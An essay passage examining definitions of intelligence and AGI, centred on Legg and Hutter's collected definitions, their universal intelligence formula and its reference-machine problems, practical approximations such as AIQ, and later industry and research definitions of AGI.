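Legg and Hutter were more critical of "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", the definition from Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet IQ test. They object that abstract thinking would then need to be defined too, and they have the same objection to definitions that appeal to imagination, creativity or consciousness. They similarly question V. A. C. Henmon's "capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", asking whether a library would count as intelligent because it in some sense possesses a great deal of knowledge.

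Legg and Hutter's own summary also depends on terms that need defining, namely goals, environments and a wide range of environments. They go on to define these with a formula, but the verbal summary doesn't settle which environments count or how to combine success in one with failure in another. It also deliberately leaves out a comparison group. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and Legg and Hutter thought this unsuitable for machines because some might be many orders of magnitude better than others and the whole distribution would shift as technology improved.

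Legg and Hutter's one-sentence summary also leaves out time, although they discuss it at length. Herbert Woodrow's definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity", led them to ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A child learns quickly but can't yet do much. If only present performance counts, the adult is more intelligent, partly because of experience. But an agent with unlimited time can try one solution after another until something works, which requires little intelligence. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

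### Counting the entries

Legg and Hutter did not sort the entries by a stated rule and count the results, but this is easy to do roughly. In the table below, an entry counts as naming goals only if it explicitly refers to a goal, end or objective that the individual or system has. Words like "problem", "task" and "success" are not enough. The last two columns count words.

| Group | Entries | Names a goal, end or objective | Uses a form of "learn" | Uses a form of "adapt" or "adjust" |
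|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | 18 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 71 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Ten of the AI researchers' 18 definitions mention goals, compared with four of the psychologists' 35 (five if David Wechsler's "act purposefully" counts) and none of the collective definitions. Dictionary definitions mostly concern learning, which only two AI researchers mention. One likely reason AI researchers mention goals more often is that they have to give a machine something to aim at, whereas people already have goals, which dictionary writers can take for granted.

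Under a looser rule that also counts solving problems, doing well at tasks and living successfully, the AI researchers' total would rise from ten to 14. The remaining four, Wang, Voss, Schank and the Japanese researcher Hideyuki Nakashima, all define intelligence by how a system changes with experience. The same disagreement divided the founders of AGI research, and it remains even under the looser rule.

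Even fewer definitions combine goals with the other half of the summary, the wide range of environments. Among the AI researchers, only David Fogel, Ricardo Gudwin, and Legg and Hutter explicitly mention both, although Newell and Simon's "any real situation" comes close. Fogel had already written in 1995 of behaviour that meets goals "in a range of environments". Legg and Hutter's summary is much closer to his definition than to any of the dictionary definitions.

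Legg and Hutter's own definition is one of the 71 entries, so their conclusion is part of their evidence. They had published it in 2006, the year before the collection. By their own account, their formal measure grew out of a ranking of agents that Hutter had worked out for AIXI, in which AIXI comes first. The collection therefore looks more like a check on an idea they already had than its source. Checking an idea this way is fine, but people who already have a conclusion in mind should be especially careful about how they choose and read their evidence.

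### Where the entries came from

Counting the entries is useful only if they are roughly independent, and many are not. Wikipedia's entry, from October 2006, lists the capacities to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend ideas and language, and learn". This is Gottfredson's list in the same order, with small changes. The American Psychological Association's entry comes from a report by an 11-member task force, three of whom had signed Gottfredson's statement. Among the AI researchers, Goertzel, Voss, Wang and Hutter all wrote for the same 2007 book on AGI.

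The psychologists' list has a bigger overlap. Nine of its 35 entries cite the same handbook, which Sternberg edited in 2000, and all nine go back to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. So about a quarter of the list consists of answers that a group of mostly American mental testers gave to one journal's questions. Three of these nine are also among the ten definitions in the companion paper. Another eight entries have no reference, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. The collection attributes one of them, "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", to Arthur Jensen, but a teaching list on the University of Illinois' *Definitions of Intelligence* page gives its author as unknown.

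The entries simplify the original contributions. The collection gives Louis Thurstone's 1921 definition in three parts, ending with the capacity to carry a modified impulse through into behaviour. Thurstone had written "volitional capacity", and he labelled this part perseverance. He thought that a person could have excellent powers of analysis and still achieve little for lack of will. The entry omits "volitional", which removes willpower from his definition. Stephen Colvin preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn, because he thought adaptation was too broad an idea that included instinct. Without that context, his entry about learning to adjust to one's environment reads like another definition based on adaptation.

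The collection leaves out Edward Thorndike, whose contribution opened the symposium. Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Because this definition judges responses by truth rather than by the person's own goals, it would have been hard to fit into the summary. Thorndike also recognised the problem of vagueness. He wrote that people who sort human behaviour according to whether it depends mainly on intellect, character or skill will agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but may agree very seldom if they try to make the division absolute.

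Terman made a complaint about the German psychologist William Stern similar to the one Legg and Hutter later made about Terman. Stern had defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. Terman agreed with another German, Ernst Meumann, that this doesn't show which kinds of adaptation are more valuable than others. He wanted psychologists to find out first what life demands of intelligence, and then to analyse the mental functions that meet those demands. In the abstract of his 1921 paper, he also warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a particular test. His objection to Stern applies to many of the adaptation entries in the collection, and also to "a wide range of environments" unless someone decides how much each environment should count.

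The sources are also culturally narrow. All 18 collective entries are in English, and nearly all the psychologists worked in Europe or North America. Sternberg and Kaufman review research on how other cultures understand intelligence. Chewa adults in Zambia, for example, emphasise social responsibility, cooperativeness and obedience, and in Zimbabwe a word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people. Legg and Hutter say of another entry that a person's culture is part of the environment, so they could reply that cooperative people achieve more of their goals in these cultures. This reply works fairly well for cooperation but less well for obedience, which serves other people's goals at least as often as one's own.

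The three common features may still be right. *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*, an encyclopedia article, also concludes that the 1921 definitions largely supplement each other, with one writer stressing learning, another abstract thinking and another judgement. But the features are Legg and Hutter's interpretation of a convenient set of quotations, and a different set could have led to a different emphasis.

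### Asking the experts directly

Sternberg and Douglas Detterman took a more systematic approach in *What Is Intelligence?* (1986), which repeated the 1921 exercise with a new group of experts. Two of the chapter titles, "Describing the Elephant" and "The Heffalump of Intelligence", suggest that some of them did not expect to agree. Sternberg and Cynthia Berg then compared the two symposia quantitatively. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, there were 24 experts in 1986, and the framework for classifying their definitions had 55 categories or combinations of categories.

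Sternberg and Kaufman report that learning and adaptation were important in both years. The new theme in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Goertzel and Pennachin similarly required an AGI to have self-understanding and self-control. Legg and Hutter do not include metacognition in their three features, although they could again treat it as a cause of success.

Nine of the 1986 contributors also appear in the 2007 collection. Sternberg's entry shows how much a definition can depend on when its author gave it. He titled his 1986 chapter "Intelligence Is Mental Self-Government", but by 2003 he preferred "successful intelligence". Legg and Hutter used the later definition, which is the only one of their ten that names goals. If they had used his 1986 chapter, perhaps none of the ten would have named them.

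Another way to measure agreement is to ask people to rate the same definitions. Monett and Lewis (2018) did this in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, which presents preliminary results from a survey of professionals in several sectors. Unlike a collection of definitions, ratings can show that a person accepts a definition they would never have written, or rejects one that Legg and Hutter would call equivalent to the person's own. But the results depend on which definitions the researchers offer and on who answers. Lewis's call for participants asked readers to pass the survey on to any *homo sapiens* who might be interested, so the respondents chose themselves. Monett and Lewis also hoped to create "a unified message" about the goal of AI, and a popular definition would help with that even if it was too vague to test a machine against.

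Researchers still tend to name abilities when they choose criteria for intelligence instead of rating whole definitions. Quantum Zeitgeist's *What Defines Intelligence* reports a survey of 303 researchers in fields such as language processing, machine learning and cognitive science. Their main criteria were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, all of which Legg and Hutter would count as causes of intelligence.

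## Can the common core be turned into an exact definition?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn this summary into a formula that gives any agent a single number, which they call its universal intelligence.

### From the sentence to the formula

The formula starts with an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent could be a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. Mathematically, the agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

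The reward gives the agent a goal. Legg and Hutter could not assume that every agent understands instructions, so they borrowed a method from animal trainers, who cannot explain a trick to a dog but can give it a treat when it gets the trick right. In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same goal of collecting reward. The environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

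Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up. The player wins both coins only if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which comes up half the time and so earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, so the best guess is two. Nobody tells the player about the bias, but an intelligent agent would notice it from the results.

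Rewards arrive over time, so Legg and Hutter had to decide how an early reward compares with a late one. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 in total and the second 36, but the second overtakes it after 640 cycles. The usual solution is discounting, which shrinks a reward by a fixed percentage for each cycle of delay. At 5 per cent a cycle, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. The percentage would also be an arbitrary number, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

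They allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. The Two Coins Game as described would not qualify because its total reward can grow forever, so its prizes would have to shrink from round to round. Early and late reward still have to be weighted against each other, but the weighting is now part of each environment. One of their examples gives a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, as long as the agent keeps changing its action. If an agent takes ten cycles to see the pattern, only about a thousandth of the total reward is left.

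Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range" as every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This includes games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even if it cannot predict the result. They see no evidence that the physical universe contains anything outside this set.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. With equal weights, the "no free lunch" theorems would also apply. These imply, roughly, that no method beats any other when every possible problem counts the same. Some critics thought these theorems made universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply, because their weights are unequal.

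Legg and Hutter based the weights on what an agent has to do in an unfamiliar environment, where many explanations fit what it has seen so far and it has to choose one. Occam's razor is the principle that it should prefer the simplest. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everybody answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. Because 10 is the correct answer on IQ tests, Legg and Hutter count using Occam's razor as part of intelligence. They want a measure that rewards it on average, even if it sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a man gives a player $10 each time the player says yes, but will shoot the player at the thirteenth yes. Yes is still the intelligent answer the thirteenth time, even though a player too unintelligent to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

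Rewarding the razor on average means giving simple environments more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity. Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin-toss results almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. The programs run on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves its weight. Putting these pieces together gives the formula:

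Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments whose rewards stay within the limit. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is. A complex environment could be very easy, for example if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

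### Why Deep Blue scores low and AIXI highest

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 4 and 10 bits long. Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. A generalist does fairly well in the two simple environments and badly in the complex one. A specialist is perfect in the complex one and useless in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
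|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.156 | 0.001 |

Deep Blue is a specialist of this kind. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. If somebody had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but engineers would have had to modify Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. That program scores below one that remembers two steps back, which scores below one that also plans two steps ahead. Planning helps, for example, on a playground slide where climbing brings no reward but sliding down brings more than resting at the bottom.

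AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is at the top of the scale. At every step, it considers all the environments that fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because the formula adds up exactly the quantity that AIXI maximises. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. They thought a person would do well in extremely simple environments, but that some learning programs might not be far behind because human brains are so specialised for information from human senses.

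### The reference machine

The value of K depends on which machine runs the programs, but only up to a limit. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. For a very long string, that hardly matters. In the formula, however, K is an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand.

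Suppose somebody designs a new reference machine with the specialist's game built in as a single short instruction. On this machine, the complexities of the three environments are 4, 6 and 1 bits. The generalist now scores 0.5 × 1/16 + 0.5 × 1/64 + 0.1 × 1/2, or about 0.089, and the specialist scores 0.5. The specialist's score is more than five times the generalist's, whereas on the first machine the generalist's score was about 160 times the specialist's. The ranking has reversed even though the agents are the same and no environment's complexity has changed by more than nine bits.

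Legg and Hutter knew that scores could shift in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the simplest one. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a badly chosen reference machine can reverse the ranking.

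In one of their proofs, they take AIXI's first action, whatever it is, and describe an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with that action and full reward forever if it starts with any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores almost 0 and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1.

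Another proof covers any behaviour a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the prescribed behaviour, then gives no reward from that point on. With enough weight on this environment, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. A version of AIXI that used these weights would also do nothing, unless it already expected almost no reward.

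Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. Allowing only natural machines would exclude them, but Leike and Hutter found no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude many rigged machines. They estimate that a machine rigged to keep AIXI to the prescribed behaviour whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

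These proofs concern the worst cases, so it would take experiments to find out whether two sensible reference machines would rank, say, a chess program and a person differently. The proofs do show that the formula is under-specified until someone chooses a reference machine.

### Simple environments and Occam's razor

Even if everyone agrees on a sensible reference machine, the weights fall so fast that simple environments determine most of the score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this when they discuss how to estimate Υ, noting that short programs "will contribute by far the greatest to the sum". In the worked example, if the generalist raised its reward in the third environment from 0.1 to 1, its score would rise by less than 0.001. Gubrud wanted his machines to run mines and plan battles, and describing either task would take a program far longer than ten bits. A machine that learned to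 do either would hardly raise its score unless it also improved at simple tasks.

A defender could answer that an agent must be a powerful learner to do well in nearly all simple environments, and that such an agent would also do well in many complex ones. This is plausible near the top of the scale. Lower down, an agent could presumably get much of the available score with a few basic habits, such as repeating whatever action was rewarded last time.

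The reason for favouring simple environments is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, the formula would still need unequal weights, and there are infinitely many possible sets of weights. The razor is sensible advice for guessing which explanation is true, but it is less obvious that a test designer should use it to decide which tasks matter.

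### Rewards, lookup tables and the Chinese room

Legg and Hutter concede that the universe does not give rewards to particular agents. When a person touches something hot, the pain comes from inside the person. But an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and that they made it part of the environment for simplicity.

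Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that the definition becomes unclear when a system has no well-defined environment, goal or reward, as with a program that generates pictures. One could build an environment in which a judge scores each picture, but then the result would depend on the judge's taste. Ng proposes another exact definition, under which a system is intelligent with respect to a concept if it can produce new examples that a chosen set of judges cannot tell from genuine ones, within some tolerance. For instance, it might produce pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. This definition handles pictures well, but somebody still has to choose the concept, the judges and the tolerance.

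Two older objections from philosophy apply to any definition that considers only behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table prepared in advance. It might pass Turing's test, but it seems to have no intelligence of its own. John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside think he understands them.

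Legg and Hutter give much the same reply to both objections. They want machines that work, so a machine with a very high Υ has a remarkable ability to solve problems whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. They argue that if understanding affects what a machine can do in some environment, Υ already reflects it, and if it doesn't, they have no need to measure it. They treat consciousness, creativity and emotion the same way.

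This is a reasonable answer for anyone who, like Gubrud, cares about what machines will do, but it is weaker as a defence of a test. An examiner can try only a sample of environments, and a table could contain only the answers to that sample. The problem remains in the full theory. Leike and Hutter, who use a version of the measure with discounted rewards, point out that an agent can score almost as high as AIXI by memorising what AIXI would do for a fixed number of steps at the start.

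### Exact but impossible to calculate

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because no general method exists for calculating K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces a string requires knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of those keep running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against a definition, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random if it has no significant regularity, which means that nobody can compress it. No finite series of tests can establish this, since there might always be a deeper pattern that the tests missed. In practice, statisticians check a sequence for many kinds of regularity and say that it seems random if they find none. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct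 a sequence with an obvious rule that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore argue that it is better to define the concept as strictly as possible and then look for better tests.

The analogy is a good argument for keeping definitions and tests apart, as with fever and thermometers, but it fails on the choice of reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes the compressed length of a sequence by only a limited number of bits, which makes no difference when the sequence is infinitely long. The choice therefore doesn't affect which infinite sequences count as random, but it can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, as the example of the generalist and the specialist showed.

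### Attempts at an approximation

Programmers can still estimate Υ on a particular machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test generates random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and uses each program as an environment. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones, so random sampling takes the place of the weights in Υ. The test discards programs that run too long, since some would never stop. It also reverses the rewards in half of the environments, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

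Legg and Veness ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs each, for up to 100,000 cycles. On the longest runs, the random agent scored lowest. Above it came an agent that mostly repeated the action with the highest average reward, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each situation. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, scored highest, and the whole order was as they expected. On shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly, so the ranking depended on the time allowed.

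The agents' ranking stayed the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the machine, such as using more symbols. But they tried only one language, BF, and they call their result a single data point. Their work also bears on the objection about simple environments, because many of the sampled programs were at least 20 symbols long, and by a length of 30 many of the environments looked incomprehensible even to them. So AIQ tests agents on more than trivial patterns, though nobody could say how those patterns relate to what people want machines to do.

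*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a test meant to work for any subject, from an animal to a future machine, however slow or fast. It is called an "anytime" test because an examiner could stop it at any moment and still get a score, though a longer test would give a more accurate one. The test adjusts the complexity of the environments to the subject's level, as some modern exams do. It also gives complex environments more weight than Υ does, and uses only environments that respond quickly and can tell good agents from bad ones.

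In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same exercises to people and to a Q-learning program to see whether the difference in scores would match the real difference in intelligence. People did no better than the program, according to Legg and Veness, who suspect that the environments, which were small and full of random patterns, suited algorithms better than people. They may be right, but anyone who wants a measure without human bias should be prepared for people to score badly, as Legg and Hutter were. Rejecting the result means relying on the ordinary idea of intelligence that the measure was supposed to make exact. A later paper listed on the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page proposed a more realistic distribution of environments.

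Researchers have recently moved further from the original formula. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy cost of intelligence, calls the measure practically uncomputable and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each weighted by difficulty. This version is easy to calculate, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights, so it is a test battery with a rule for combining the scores.

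*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) keeps the idea of complexity but uses a language model as the reference machine. The test consists of sequences to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements. The difficulty of a sequence is the lowest score of any hint, such as "chemical elements", that enables the reference model to continue it. The score adds the improbability of the hint's words, as calculated by the model after reading the sequence, to a term that depends on how long the model takes to work out the answer. Unlike K, this kind of complexity is computable, although in practice the test gives only an upper estimate. The test also excludes ambiguous sequences such as a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with another c, if each letter appears once more than the last, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice.

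With a small open model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 candidate sequences passed every check. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve models, and fewer models correctly continued the more difficult sequences (a correlation of −0.79). The models' scores also agreed fairly well with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from other benchmarks. The hardest sequences were well beyond the strongest of the twelve, GPT-5.6 Sol, although a much weaker model was used to certify them. That makes the method promising for machines more capable than the people testing them.

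The study also used two other reference machines, which gives some evidence of how much the choice matters. The broad order was stable, with the same two small models always at the bottom, but some close rivals changed places. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved two thirds of the sequences at a difficulty of 69 bits, compared with 59 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With Phi-4, another small model, the figures were 59 and 71. The change may be partly due to each machine certifying a somewhat different set of sequences. The results roughly match Legg and Hutter's prediction that sensible machines mostly agree and that the choice matters when agents are close.

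With a language model as the reference machine instead of BF, a pattern is simple if it is easy to describe in English to a model trained on an enormous amount of English. This makes the test more relevant to people but less universal. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the bias towards English and Western culture and suggests changing the models to test other languages and cultures. The test also contains only sequences, so the agent never has to act. Legg and Hutter had criticised an earlier test of the same kind for this, arguing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

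### What the formula settles

The formula does specify which tasks count, because it includes every computable environment that respects the reward limit. Like the verbal summary, it has no comparison group. As a result, a machine's score alone doesn't show whether the machine matches a person, because nobody knows a person's Υ.

Legg and Hutter's definition specifies some conditions exactly and leaves out others. They deliberately exclude the amount of computation an agent uses, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. The environment also waits for the agent's next action, so taking longer to think does not lower the agent's score. How quickly an agent has to learn depends on when each environment gives rewards, and therefore on which environments have the most weight.

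The formula sets no level that a machine must reach to count as generally intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents this as an advantage. It uses the measure as an imagined scale with AIXI at the far end, and argues that a continuous scale needs no exact point at which AGI begins. This works well enough for discussing where AI is heading, but anyone deciding whether a particular machine is AGI would need a threshold. They would also have to set a separate one for each reference machine, since a score of 0.1 can be good on one and poor on another.

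Most of the remaining ambiguity is in the aggregation rule. A weighted sum is exact, and it lets strength in one environment make up for weakness in another. But the weights depend on the reference machine, so choosing the machine means deciding which environments matter most, and the founding definitions left that decision to the reader. Two examiners who chose different machines could apply the formula correctly to the same pair of agents and rank them differently.

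## How do later definitions of AGI reuse the same lists?

Since 2007, most people who have defined AGI have gone back to using ordinary words instead of a formula. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) gave one reason in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They pointed out that even if every researcher accepted Legg and Hutter's formula, it would not address "the human-level part of AGI". People do best in the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops, and nobody has formally described those environments. Legg himself now defines AGI by comparing machines with people.

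*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, sorts current definitions of AGI into four families. Task-breadth definitions require a machine to do the intellectual tasks that people do. Task-transfer definitions require it to be able to learn those tasks. Capability-ensemble definitions list abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory. Unifying-mechanism definitions require a particular kind of inner working, such as a model of the world, that should produce all the abilities. Kriuk finds every family unsatisfactory, and he has an interest in doing so because he proposes a different goal. The grouping is still useful to readers who don't share that goal.

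### Lists of capabilities

Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel, developed their roadmap around a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. They listed 14 areas of human competence, including perception, memory, reasoning, planning, emotion and building things, and divided each into smaller abilities, such as smell under perception and deferred gratification under motivation. Sympathy and empathy appear under both emotion and the modelling of oneself and others, so an examiner who averaged over the smaller abilities would count them twice. Adams and colleagues wanted researchers to consider many kinds of ability before writing tasks, because it is otherwise too easy to choose only tasks that suit a particular test environment. They did not intend the list as a score sheet. They call it "evocative" and say that cognitive science could not yet support a complete one.

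Adams and colleagues took some of their roadmap from earlier lists, which they credit. They reused, with a few changes, John Laird and Robert Wray's eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, and their 12 requirements for the design of a system. One requirement is that the system should "realize a symbol system", which Newell and Simon had thought necessary for general intelligence.

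A list of capabilities can show which abilities a machine has, but on its own it doesn't show how close the machine is to AGI. Goertzel, in a 2014 survey of mathematical, engineering and biologically inspired approaches to defining AGI, concluded that recognising a human-level machine might be fairly straightforward, while measures of partial progress were "controversial and problematic". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes his test for the finished machine, in which a robot enrols in a human university, takes classes in the same way as people and gets its degree. The university decides which tasks count, what standard to apply and how to combine the marks. Nobody has made those decisions for partial progress, so nobody can tell whether a machine that remembers well but cannot plan is closer to the goal than one that plans well but forgets.

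The best-known reuse of a list is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of an early version of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. They used Gottfredson's sentence, which they credited to a group of 52 psychologists, as their working definition of intelligence. They tested the model on the abilities in that sentence with unusual tasks it was unlikely to have seen, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system.

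Bubeck and colleagues called the definition vague and incomplete, noted that it gives no way to measure or compare the abilities, and described their own method as somewhat subjective and informal. GPT-4 also did not fully meet the definition. It was weak at planning, and it arguably failed the requirement to "learn quickly and learn from experience" entirely, since conversations did not permanently change it. Gottfredson's sentence has no rule for combining the abilities it lists, so it doesn't determine whether a system that reasons well but does not learn from experience is intelligent. The researchers could avoid that question by claiming only "sparks" of AGI.

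Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that the paper was a public relations pitch in the format of a research paper. The psychologist Gary Marcus raised an objection that matters more for measurement, which was that outsiders could not check the results because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data. Mitchell told *Scientific American* that popular benchmarks cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. Unusual tasks reduce this problem, but nobody can tell by how much without the training data.

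Researchers are still writing lists of abilities and borrowing them from psychology. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of how mental abilities are related. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google, proposes a "Cognitive Taxonomy" of the important aspects of human thinking that an AGI should match.

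Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead lists the properties of "powerful AI". It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and writing. It has the keyboard, mouse, video and internet access of a remote worker, and it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies can run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Only the item about intelligence resembles Gottfredson's list. The others mostly concern tools, time and speed, which other authors tend to leave out. The comparison with Nobel laureates is much less precise than the other items, because laureates are often ordinary outside their own fields and there is no Nobel Prize for programming.

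### Breadth of tasks

Adams and colleagues thought that people's abilities vary too much to allow a detailed measurement system for AGI, so they adopted a simpler goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research. In 2005 Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would mean machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this definition echoes Nilsson's. The two definitions are close, but the Charter does not mention Nilsson, and OpenAI could have arrived at its wording independently.

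The two definitions also differ. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and he argued against building a special-purpose system for each. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention learning, and its plural "systems", like Gubrud's, might include a large collection of narrow programs. But OpenAI requires machines to outperform people, whereas Nilsson required only that machines could take over the tasks.

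*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the Charter wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose a small town has ten workers, six care workers who earn £20,000 each and four lawyers who earn £50,000 each. A machine that outperforms only the lawyers does better at 40 per cent of the jobs, which is not most of them. But the lawyers earn £200,000 of the town's £320,000 in wages, so the machine does better at 62.5 per cent of the work by value. Unpaid work is a further problem, because raising one's own children is valuable but people disagree about whether it is *economically* valuable.

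Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested an "Economic Turing Test" that answers some of these questions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) explains that an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would declare "transformative AI", his preferred term, once an agent could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This replaces "most" with a specific share and a way to measure it, and the employer decides how good the work must be. The paper also discusses a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. That number is exact, but profits depend on prices, competitors and accounting as well as on what the machine can do.

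According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new principles put less weight on AGI than its Charter did.

Google DeepMind's leaders usually define AGI by cognitive tasks instead of paid work. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Fletcher and Khan quote a 2025 company definition that requires AI to be at least as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks". Legg, a co-founder, wrote on social media that he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. All three resemble the description that Legg and Goertzel were using in the early 2000s, and some borrowing is likely because Legg is at the company. But the definitions differ in how many tasks they require. Out of a thousand cognitive tasks, 501 would be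 "most", while "virtually all" would presumably mean at least 950.

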